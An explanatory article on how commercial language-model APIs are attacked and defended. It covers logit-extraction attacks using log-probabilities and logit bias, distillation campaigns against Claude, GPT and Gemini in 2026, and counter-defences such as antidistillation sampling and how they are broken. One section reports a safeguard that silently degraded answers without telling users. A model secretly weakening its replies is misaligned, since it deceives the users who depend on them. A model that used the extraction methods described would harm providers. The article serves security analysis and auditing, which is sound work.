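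Hosts of open-weight models have little to protect by withholding log-probabilities, since the weights are already public. A host might still want to hide log-probabilities for a customer's private fine-tuned version, or for a product with a secret system prompt.

### Which restrictions had a security reason

Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, write that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in early 2024 in response to the attack. OpenAI's change closely fits that explanation, because it kept both logit bias and log-probabilities but stopped the bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities, an effect the cheapest attacks relied on.

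There is weaker evidence that the 2023 limit on log-probabilities for prompt tokens was a security measure. Carlini and colleagues mention it as an example of a common kind of security defence, which suggests that purpose but doesn't establish it. Customers had other theories, including that OpenAI wanted to stop people from checking whether its models had memorised copyrighted text.

OpenAI lists the restriction on reasoning models in its guides to GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 but gives no reason for it. A wish to protect the output layer would not explain it well, because GPT-5.2 presumably uses the same output layer whether reasoning is on or off, and an attacker could turn reasoning off to avoid the restriction.

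One guess is that OpenAI worried log-probabilities would reveal something about the hidden reasoning, much as they can reveal a hidden prompt. Another is that it thought them less useful, since a model that has already worked out its answer might give that answer a probability close to 100% whether or not it is right.

The guides restrict two sampling controls, temperature and top_p, in the same cases as log-probabilities. This could be because OpenAI's reasoning models need fixed sampling settings, or because OpenAI was worried about leaks. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature can also leak information about logits.

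Google confirmed in a forum reply that it intentionally removed log-probabilities from Gemini 3, but didn't explain why. It may have been concerned about copying or cost, or have decided that too few customers used the feature.

### Replacing or separating logit bias

Providers could have protected the output layer in other ways, most simply by removing logit bias, which all the attacks by Carlini and colleagues require. But customers would then lose a way to keep a model's output in a required format or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

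As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list. Customers could ban tokens but could not raise or lower a token's logit by a chosen amount. A block-list would support some of the uses of logit bias and, in their view, still prevent the attack.

A badly designed block-list could still leak logits. Suppose the API shows the top two tokens and calculates their log-probabilities after removing any banned ones. In the three-token example, a caller who bans "Sorry" would see "Sure" at −0.31 and "Well" at −1.31, so the logit of "Well" is 1 below that of "Sure". The caller already knew the gap between "Sure" and "Sorry". With a long enough block-list, the caller could repeat this across the whole vocabulary.

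A provider can prevent callers from finding a model's width this way by limiting how many tokens they can ban. With 300 banned tokens and a top-20 display, a caller sees at most 320 tokens per prompt, but finding a width of 4,096 requires more than 4,096 tokens. Alternatively, the provider can return the log-probabilities from before the bans were applied, as OpenAI has done with logit bias since March 2024.

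A provider could also keep both logit bias and log-probabilities but refuse requests that use them together. This prevents the cheapest attack on the output layer. It mainly hurts customers who used logit bias to get log-probabilities for a chosen set of answers.

The attack is still possible when the two features are separated, because a caller can reconstruct logits without log-probabilities by finding how much bias makes the model pick each token. The simplest method is a binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each query. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, it took 10 queries per logit and gave about 7 bits of precision. Their best method took 3.7 queries per logit and gave 18 bits.

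With OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens, each reply revealed only which of about 300 tokens scored highest, or roughly eight bits of information. Under simplifying assumptions, Carlini and colleagues calculated that their best method needed at most about one more query per logit than the minimum possible, which leaves little room for improvement.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack costs about ten times as much when a caller can't combine logit bias with log-probabilities. At that rate, finding the width of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $2,000 instead of $200, and recovering its output layer about $20,000 instead of $2,000. The increase might deter a hobbyist, but probably not a rival company. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some Chat Completions models, so the more expensive attack may remain possible on those.

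OpenAI's version of the separation could have left another gap. A caller can use a strong bias to make the model pick an unlikely token, and if the API then returned that token's original log-probability, each query would reveal one logit. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that OpenAI masks the value for any chosen token outside the top 20, which would close this gap.

### Returning fewer or less precise numbers

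Reducing K makes each response less informative, which could hinder distillation. However, the results of Anshumann and colleagues suggest that distillation from the top 20 log-probabilities alone already works poorly. A lower K would also inconvenience some customers. For example, a developer whose model sorts messages into 15 categories may need a log-probability for each one.

A low K doesn't protect the output layer if logit bias still affects the numbers. Carlini and colleagues designed an attack for an API that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only one change to any other token, lowering its logit by 1. Lowering a hidden token's logit makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals the hidden token's probability:

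p = (1 − P/P′) / (1 − 1/e)

P is the top token's probability before the change, P′ is its probability afterwards, and p is the hidden token's original probability. In the three-token example, lowering the logit of "Well" by 1 raises the probability of "Sorry" from 66.5% to 70.5%. The formula then correctly gives 9.0% for "Well", even though "Well" never appeared in a response.

This attack takes about one query per logit but recovers only about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 for the standard top-5 attack. Rare tokens are hard to measure because lowering their logits barely raises the top token's probability. If the hidden token has a probability of one in a million, lowering its logit by 1 produces an increase of less than one part in a million.

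Rounding the log-probabilities would make this attack much harder, since the API would no longer show such small changes. It would also hide the fine differences that reveal a model's number format. Most customers would hardly notice rounding to two decimal places, which would change each probability by at most about half a percent of its value.

Rounding can fail to hide exact log-probabilities if a caller can use logit bias to shift them before the API rounds them. Suppose a rare token has a log-probability of −8.413, which the API returns as −8.41. The caller raises the token's bias in tiny steps, and the returned value changes to −8.40 once the bias passes 0.008. The rounding boundary is at −8.405, so the original value must have been −8.413. This method stopped working on OpenAI's API when logit bias no longer affected the returned log-probabilities.

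A provider could instead add random noise to the logits. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on GPT-2, ada and babbage and found that more noise made the recovered layer less accurate, though it would also make the API's answers less useful. They called these experiments preliminary and didn't recommend how much noise to add.

Running a model with less precise weights doesn't add enough noise to stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested Llama-7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and recovered the same width each time, from the same number of queries.

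Noise that changes with every query offers limited protection, because averaging 100 responses to the same query reduces it to a tenth. Commercial log-probabilities already vary a little between identical queries. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw each token's log-probability fluctuate around a stable average.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues kept the noise the same whenever a prompt was repeated. An attacker could still try sending many more prompts than the attack normally needs. The true responses all lie in the same small space, while the noise points in a different direction for each prompt, so extra data should help separate the two. Small amounts of noise probably do little to prevent distillation either, because a student model learns from many positions and the errors tend to cancel out.

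### Limiting and monitoring queries

Because an attacker needs many logits for each prompt, Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting how many times anyone can use logit bias with the same prompt. If each query reveals at most five logits, 800 queries reveal no more than 4,000, too few to find a model width of 4,096. Most customers would never reach the limit, since they have little reason to send one prompt hundreds of times with different biases.

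The provider has to choose the limit independently of the model's width, or an attacker could infer the width from the limit. An attacker could also divide the queries among several accounts. To prevent that, the provider would have to track prompts across all its customers, which Carlini and colleagues warn could create serious privacy risks.

A general limit on the number of queries would slow the attack but might not stop it. Finding the width of each GPT-3.5-turbo model took up to 40 million queries, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the output layer would take up to 400 million. At 10,000 queries a minute, the first would take about three days and the second about four weeks. Copying a model's behaviour can require far fewer queries. Jahan and Sun copied a medical model using 48,000 questions, which would take about five minutes at the same rate.

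A provider could look for suspicious patterns instead of limiting everyone. An account that sends random prompts and works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time is probably trying to reconstruct logits. Ordinary customers would keep both features, but some could lose access by mistake, and the provider would have to monitor their queries. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated earlier detection systems of this kind. To avoid detection, an attacker could choose tokens in random order, use realistic prompts and mix in ordinary requests.

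### Changing or disguising the output layer

A provider could change the model instead of the API. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the output layer into two matrices with a nonlinear step in between. The first matrix would expand the internal vector to more numbers than there are tokens, and the second would turn those numbers into logits. The logits would no longer be weighted sums of one another. This would also defeat other methods that rely on the linear pattern, such as the shortcut for calculating hidden log-probabilities.

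Customers would keep every API feature, but running the model would cost more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second matrix would have at least 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary output layer for a model of width 4,096. The provider would also need to train the model with the new design.

A less demanding option is to disguise the width of a finished model. The provider adds extra columns to the output layer and feeds them random numbers each time the model runs. The added values have to be large enough to look like real dimensions but too small to noticeably affect the model's predictions. Using this method, Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

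The added columns make the model look wider than it is, but they don't remove the real output layer from the responses. If the random numbers change with every query, an attacker may be able to expose them by repeating a prompt, because the genuine part of the response stays the same and any differences come from the added columns. The provider could prevent this by calculating the added numbers from the prompt, so that the same prompt always produces the same numbers.

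## Copying from text alone and the distillation disputes of 2026

A provider that withholds log-probabilities still has to return text, and a student model can learn from text alone. In the experiment on school mathematics, written solutions passed on 96.1% of the teacher's added skill. Anthropic isn't known to have ever offered log-probabilities through its public API, so its Claude models are a good test of how well withholding them protects a commercial service. In 2026 Anthropic nevertheless accused several Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities, and the US government alleged that models from OpenAI, Google and xAI had been copied too.

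### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
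| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step programming and coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. It also says one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

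Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It summarised this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation of their models that month. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

Chinese researchers have openly described smaller projects of the same kind. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, cites a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The team translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI's reasoning models didn't offer log-probabilities at the time, so the team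 had only text to use.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the first three. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total Anthropic had reported in February. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's replies, and saving the exchanges as training data.

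### The claim that copies lack safeguards

Anthropic gave the loss of safeguards as a main reason for treating these campaigns as a security threat. In its February post, it wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and a few sentences later that they are "unlikely to retain" them. It reported no test of either claim, such as refusal rates for Claude and the accused companies' models on the same harmful requests.

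The September report says more definitely that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". It refers to Anthropic's own research on distillation but doesn't name the models or give measurements. The findings it describes are about abilities, including that a model distilled from a leading one can become better at dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with them too. That would make a copy's lack of safeguards more serious, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards are missing.

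In published experiments, some student models lost refusals during distillation while others kept or gained them, depending largely on their own training. The accused companies also train their models further after any copying, so a Moonshot model might answer a dangerous request because Moonshot did little safety training of its own. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the separate classifiers that screen Claude's traffic, since nobody can acquire those by training on Claude's replies.

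A copier can also choose which restrictions to teach its model. DeepSeek sent Claude politically sensitive prompts, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's text to add a restriction that Claude didn't have.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation could strip away guardrails that keep a model's output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These guardrails are different from the ones that make a model refuse weapons requests, so evidence about such refusals wouldn't settle whether distillation removes them.

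### The US advisory and China's response

By July, the Trump administration was accusing Moonshot of copying from Anthropic while defending open-weight models in general, Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew.

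The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is evidence of the effort that went into collecting data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved the models.

The dates in the advisory can't all be right. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of one of its models.

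US officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct that was theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Both governments accept that distillation can be legitimate. The agencies call it a useful research technique, and Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about false accounts, breached contracts and using the results to build a competitor. AsiaOne reports that distillation isn't illegal, and that Chinese government documents encourage it but do not direct companies to copy American models.

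### How much copying explains

The US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, examined Anthropic's February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to make a noticeable difference to a major model. He took the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more seriously because, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would together have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Lambert's team had used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train its model, Olmo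 3.

Lambert still doubted that copying was crucial. Adding another model's output to a training programme is a research problem, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes the student worse. He thought copying appealed to Chinese companies mainly as a substitute for computing power. A company that can't buy enough chips can pay to have someone else's chips generate its training data, and a fake account is much easier to get than thousands of smuggled processors.

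The number of exchanges matters less if the copier wants one narrow skill. The mathematics student needed only 2,000 written solutions, although it had the advantage of starting from the teacher's own base model. Anthropic says its research found large gains in programming, reasoning and multi-step work from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it hasn't published those results either.

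Lambert also argued that copying becomes less useful as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. The model has to generate those attempts itself, so text copied from another company's model can't replace them.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on copied text can still help before reinforcement learning. They trained small models on mathematics problems with distillation, reinforcement learning or both. Reinforcement learning usually beat distillation, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone. Distillation increased the number of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts. This matters because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to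 learn from. If distillation raises a model's success rate on a problem from zero to one attempt in 50, further training can make that success more reliable.

The experiments with both stages used models of at most three billion parameters, so they don't show how much Moonshot or Alibaba gained. Measuring that would require training the same large model with and without Claude's text, which only the companies could do.

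### Whether training on text is distillation

Lambert objects to the word "distillation" as well as to the size of the claims. Knowledge distillation originally meant training a student model to match its teacher's probability distribution. He argues that this is impossible through an API that doesn't expose the distribution, and prefers the term "synthetic data" for text from a stronger model. Developers everywhere use synthetic data, so his term makes the practice sound more ordinary than "distillation attack" does.

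The broader use of the word also has a technical basis. Javaheri and colleagues trace the practice of training on a teacher's written answers, under the name sequence-level knowledge distillation, to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush. The two kinds of training also have the same target. When a student learns from text, its penalty for each token is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that the teacher picked. If the teacher picks token i with probability pᵢ, the average penalty over many samples is

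−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ = D(P‖Q) − Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The last term depends only on the teacher, so the student can reduce its average penalty only by reducing the KL divergence. In the three-token example, a student that gives each token a probability of one third has an average penalty of 1.10, of which 0.83 is unavoidable and 0.27 is the divergence from the teacher. Training on text therefore moves the student towards the same distribution as training on log-probabilities would, but with far more noise at each position.

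Lambert's objection is stronger for the other ways Chinese companies used Claude. Some had it grade answers, clean up data or write software for training models. A student model can learn from Claude's grades through reinforcement learning without imitating Claude's text. These uses may break the same contract, but counting all the exchanges as distillation overstates how much text the students learned from.

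Other critics point to the accusers' own conduct. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion settlement it had agreed to in September 2025 with authors who sued it for downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts, but it helps explain why some readers had little sympathy for accusations of theft.

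### Contract terms, accounts and traffic

OpenAI's terms restrict customers' use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing system without permission. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers worried about such terms in 2022 and 2023, then stopped worrying because no company took action against small developers.

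A contract is also hard to enforce against someone who uses a reseller to hide their identity. Anthropic says SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts from data vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. A company that only buys transcripts may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

Providers therefore try to keep copiers from getting accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it found fraudsters used most. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. These measures make copying harder but do not stop it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool.

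Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests. In its example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

Copying from text is harder to spot than an attack on the output layer because the requests can look exactly like normal use. Anthropic says Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations and programming sessions through Claude, so the prompts came from people's actual work. In such cases the provider has to rely on account and network data, since the content of the requests offers little evidence of copying.

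A provider can also restrict answers on a particular subject to make that skill harder to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because safeguards blocked or degraded its requests. Zhipu's employees moved to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Javaheri and colleagues consider this defence sensible because the provider already wants to limit those answers. The defence can't protect programming or mathematics in general, because paying customers want those answers as much as copiers do.

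### Hiding the reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is valuable training data, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only a summary of it. Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, so Anthropic's API gives the developer an encrypted copy, called a thinking block, to send back with the next message.

Copiers found ways to make Claude decrypt a block and print its contents, often by editing the conversation that came before it. Anthropic responded with a rule, which it explains in its developer guide *Preserved thinking*. The API checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let it discard the block and continue.

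On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies only to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. Another rule, on the newest Fable and Mythos models and on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, prevents an account from using blocks that an unrelated account created. This stops a copier from moving saved conversations to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

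Some honest customers lose a feature they used, as with the limits on logit bias. Developers edit earlier messages to shorten a long conversation, insert a reminder or change the available tools. Anthropic offers other ways to do each of these, but developers have to adapt their software. Discarding the blocks instead can make Claude generate many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

Hiding the full reasoning may achieve less than providers hope, because the summaries are informative too. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, Javaheri and colleagues trained a small student model on only the answers and summaries each API returns, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For the Claude and GPT models, where they could make the comparison, this student was about as good at mathematics as one trained on the complete reasoning. In a similar test on open-weight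 models, the student trained on summaries was behind the one trained on full reasoning before reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested only mathematics, and they didn't test the companies' strongest models. But they argue that the problem is general, because an explanation that helps a customer follow a proof also helps a student model learn to write one.

### Weakening answers without notice

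A provider can deliberately give a worse answer instead of blocking a request. Anthropic announced such a safeguard in June 2026 in Claude Fable 5's system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. It covered requests about developing leading language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable would still reply, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal vectors.

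WinBuzzer reported that this hidden safeguard applied to suspected distillation, but the system card contradicts this. The passage that Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, and Willison (2026) also quotes, lists distillation attempts with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as areas where users could see that a safeguard had intervened. The hidden safeguard's purpose does overlap with preventing distillation, because Anthropic justified it as a way to enforce its ban on using Claude to build competing models.

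Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Critics replied that users could not tell whether they were affected. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the approach "shockingly hostile" and said it could silently damage many kinds of work, including some of his own. A researcher who got a bad answer might blame the model, or build on the answer without noticing it was bad.

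Anthropic apologised within days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice each time. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restriction.

The notices weaken security because attackers can see which requests a safeguard has caught, which makes it easier to test extraction methods. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

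Three months after the apology, the three US agencies recommended the hidden approach for suspected distillers, advising American companies to "subtly alter responses" to make copying less rewarding. In the same advisory, they noted that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer mistaken for a copier is less likely to have such checks.

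### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could make all of its text harder to learn from instead of trying to identify copiers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by changing how the model picks its tokens. The text is meant to stay useful to readers while making any student model trained on it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.

The provider doesn't know what student a copier will use, so it chooses a small proxy model to stand in for it. It calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would harm its mathematics the most, and saves a second copy of the proxy with that change. For each possible next token, it then compares the two:

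Δ = [log p(token | harmed proxy) − log p(token | original proxy)] / ε

Here ε is the size of the change. The provider samples the next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p(token | teacher) / τ + λΔ)

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Like proxy-tuning, the method adds the difference between two small models to a large model's log-probabilities, but here the difference comes from harming the small model instead of aligning it.

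The formula gives higher scores to tokens that become more likely when the proxy gets worse at mathematics. The provider wants tokens that would make the proxy worse if it trained on them, and these are very nearly the same tokens. For example, suppose a proxy has only two weights. Its mathematics gets worse fastest when the weights move in the direction (2, 1), and the probability of "therefore" rises fastest when they move in the direction (1, −1.5). Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1.5) = 0.5. This number measures both how much training on "therefore" harms the proxy's mathematics and how much harming its mathematics raises the probability of "therefore". So the provider can find Δ for the whole vocabulary by running two small models once per token, without testing the effect of training on every word.

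Suppose the teacher would choose "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 40%, and that Δ is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "therefore". With τ and λ both set to 1, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. Either word suits a reader, but the teacher now usually picks the one that is more harmful to a student model. Other substitutions make the answer worse for the reader too, so the teacher makes more mistakes as λ increases.

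Savani and colleagues tested the method with three different models, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. In one comparison, the teacher still solved 70% of problems, but training on its text made the student worse than not training on it. Raising the temperature, a cruder way to spoil the text, had the same effect only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

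Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe a trade-off in which the student's accuracy drops by about 40% when the teacher's drops by 20%. They then repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, but assumed the copier would make some effort to get around the defence.

The altered text often repeated itself. Deleting the repetitions, which takes no extra queries, was enough to make the text worth training on again at all five defence strengths tested. Allowing the copier twice as many queries, so that it could retry problems the teacher had got wrong, restored nearly all of the student's accuracy at the three weakest strengths. Libon and colleagues consider the extra queries a fair assumption, because honest customers would also have to retry when the defence gave them wrong answers.

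The result also depended on whether the API let the copier supply the first word of each reply. When it did, the student's accuracy recovered almost completely at all five strengths, given enough queries. Anthropic has removed this option, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek's API still offers it.

Javaheri and colleagues tried reinforcement learning instead of cleaning the text. They tested three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings nearly matched one trained on unaltered text and outperformed one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but no provider could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance. The researchers thought customers probably wouldn't accept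 even the 10% loss.

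## What auditors lose and who still gets access

People copying a model mostly don't need log-probabilities, because they can train on the text it produces. Outside auditors have fewer substitutes. Log-probabilities let them cheaply detect when a provider has changed a model, and could help them prove which model produced a response. They also make it easier to estimate how readily a model repeats its training data.

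### Detecting silent changes

A provider can change a model without changing its name. It might switch to a compressed version to save money, retrain the model to block a new jailbreak, or edit a hidden system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached people using xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a faulty update for the third.

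Monitoring a model's text output for such changes is expensive. A project called DailyBench ran standard tests on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the top log-probabilities. They do this several times, then repeat it later. The numbers vary slightly even if nothing has changed, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other customers' requests. The method therefore compares averages:

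S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the responses, aᵢ is token i's average log-probability in the earlier batch, and bᵢ is its average in the later one. When a response omits a token, the method uses the lowest log-probability shown in that response, since the true value can't be higher.

Suppose an update changes the probabilities of "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% to 64%, 27% and 9%. The average log-probability falls by 0.04 for "Sorry", rises by 0.10 for "Sure" and stays the same for "Well", so S, the mean absolute change, is about 0.05. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need thousands of replies to notice the difference.

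To test whether S is larger than chance would explain, the method repeatedly shuffles the responses from both batches into two random groups and recalculates S. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

The researchers tested the method on five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each by training it further, adding noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They also tried two methods that use only text:

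| What the method compares | Accuracy | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably detected | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 1/1,024 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

Accuracy here is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5. The margins of error for the top two methods overlap, but at GPT-4.1's prices, log-probability tracking was about 1,000 times cheaper than one text method and 2,400 times cheaper than the other.

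Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which slightly adjusts all of a model's weights after one example conversation. LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, was harder for all three methods to detect. On the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. One was among xAI's 14 endpoints, and none were among OpenAI's 19. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

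Because the researchers couldn't confirm changes, they counted only large ones, with S above 1 and far above the endpoint's usual level. An S of 1 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The survey would therefore have missed updates as small as those in the laboratory test, and OpenAI's models may have changed too little to be counted.

Auditors can't tell from a high S what changed. New chips, a different system prompt and weaker safety training could each produce the same value. In one case, the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, so the provider had probably only changed how the software split text into tokens.

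A low S does not prove safety either. If a provider removed a separate filter that had been blocking dangerous replies, the model's log-probabilities after "x" would stay the same. The method is best used as an alarm that prompts fuller tests, as the researchers suggest. To check safety, an auditor would then have to send harmful requests and read the replies.

Log-probability tracking doesn't work on models that return no log-probabilities, which by September 2026 included GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3. An auditor could easily afford to run the algebra test on one such model for $332 a year, but running it on all 189 endpoints would cost about $63,000 a year at the same prices, compared with $26 for log-probability tracking. A provider can also obstruct tracking without removing log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models for customers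 using them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Proving which model produced a response

Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the ellipse on which a model's log-probabilities lie to settle disputes about which model produced an output. Suppose a user sues over a harmful reply and the provider denies that its model wrote it. If the law had required the provider to give the model's ellipse to a trusted third party, that party could check whether the log-probabilities behind the reply lie on it.

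The idea comes from message authentication, in which two parties share a secret key. The sender uses it to calculate a tag for each message, and the recipient uses it to check the tag. In the proposed system, the ellipse is the key, and a complete set of log-probabilities is both the message and its tag.

The ellipse must stay secret because anyone who knows it can forge a response. In the four-token toy model, a forger could pick any internal vector of length 1, such as (0.8, 0.6), and apply the output layer. The logits, 0.8 for "Sorry", 0.6 for "Well", 1.4 for "Sure" and 0.2 for "The", would pass the check even though the model never ran. The third party could also do this, so both sides of a dispute would have to trust it not to.

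Someone without the ellipse could still fake a harmful reply by reusing real responses. Each set of log-probabilities covers only one token, so they could collect sets from harmless conversations and arrange them so that the top tokens formed the reply. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the third party could search a database of everything the model had produced, though the database might be too expensive to maintain. Alternatively, it could use an inverter, which reconstructs earlier text from log-probabilities, to check that each set fits the words before it.

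The larger obstacle is that the ellipse can't be detected from the words of a reply. The user would need thousands of log-probabilities for each token, and commercial APIs return at most 20. Returning thousands would make a provider's output layer much easier to copy. A cooperative provider could instead attach an ordinary digital signature to each reply, which anyone could check and which would reveal no log-probabilities.

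### Measuring how readily a model repeats its training data

Models sometimes reproduce private or copyrighted text from their training data. Auditors often assess this risk indirectly, by testing whether they can tell that a particular text was in the training data. In *Beyond Indistinguishability* (April 2026), Liu, Evans and Xiong proved that a model can do well on such a test and still be likely to recite protected text, or do badly and be unlikely to recite it.

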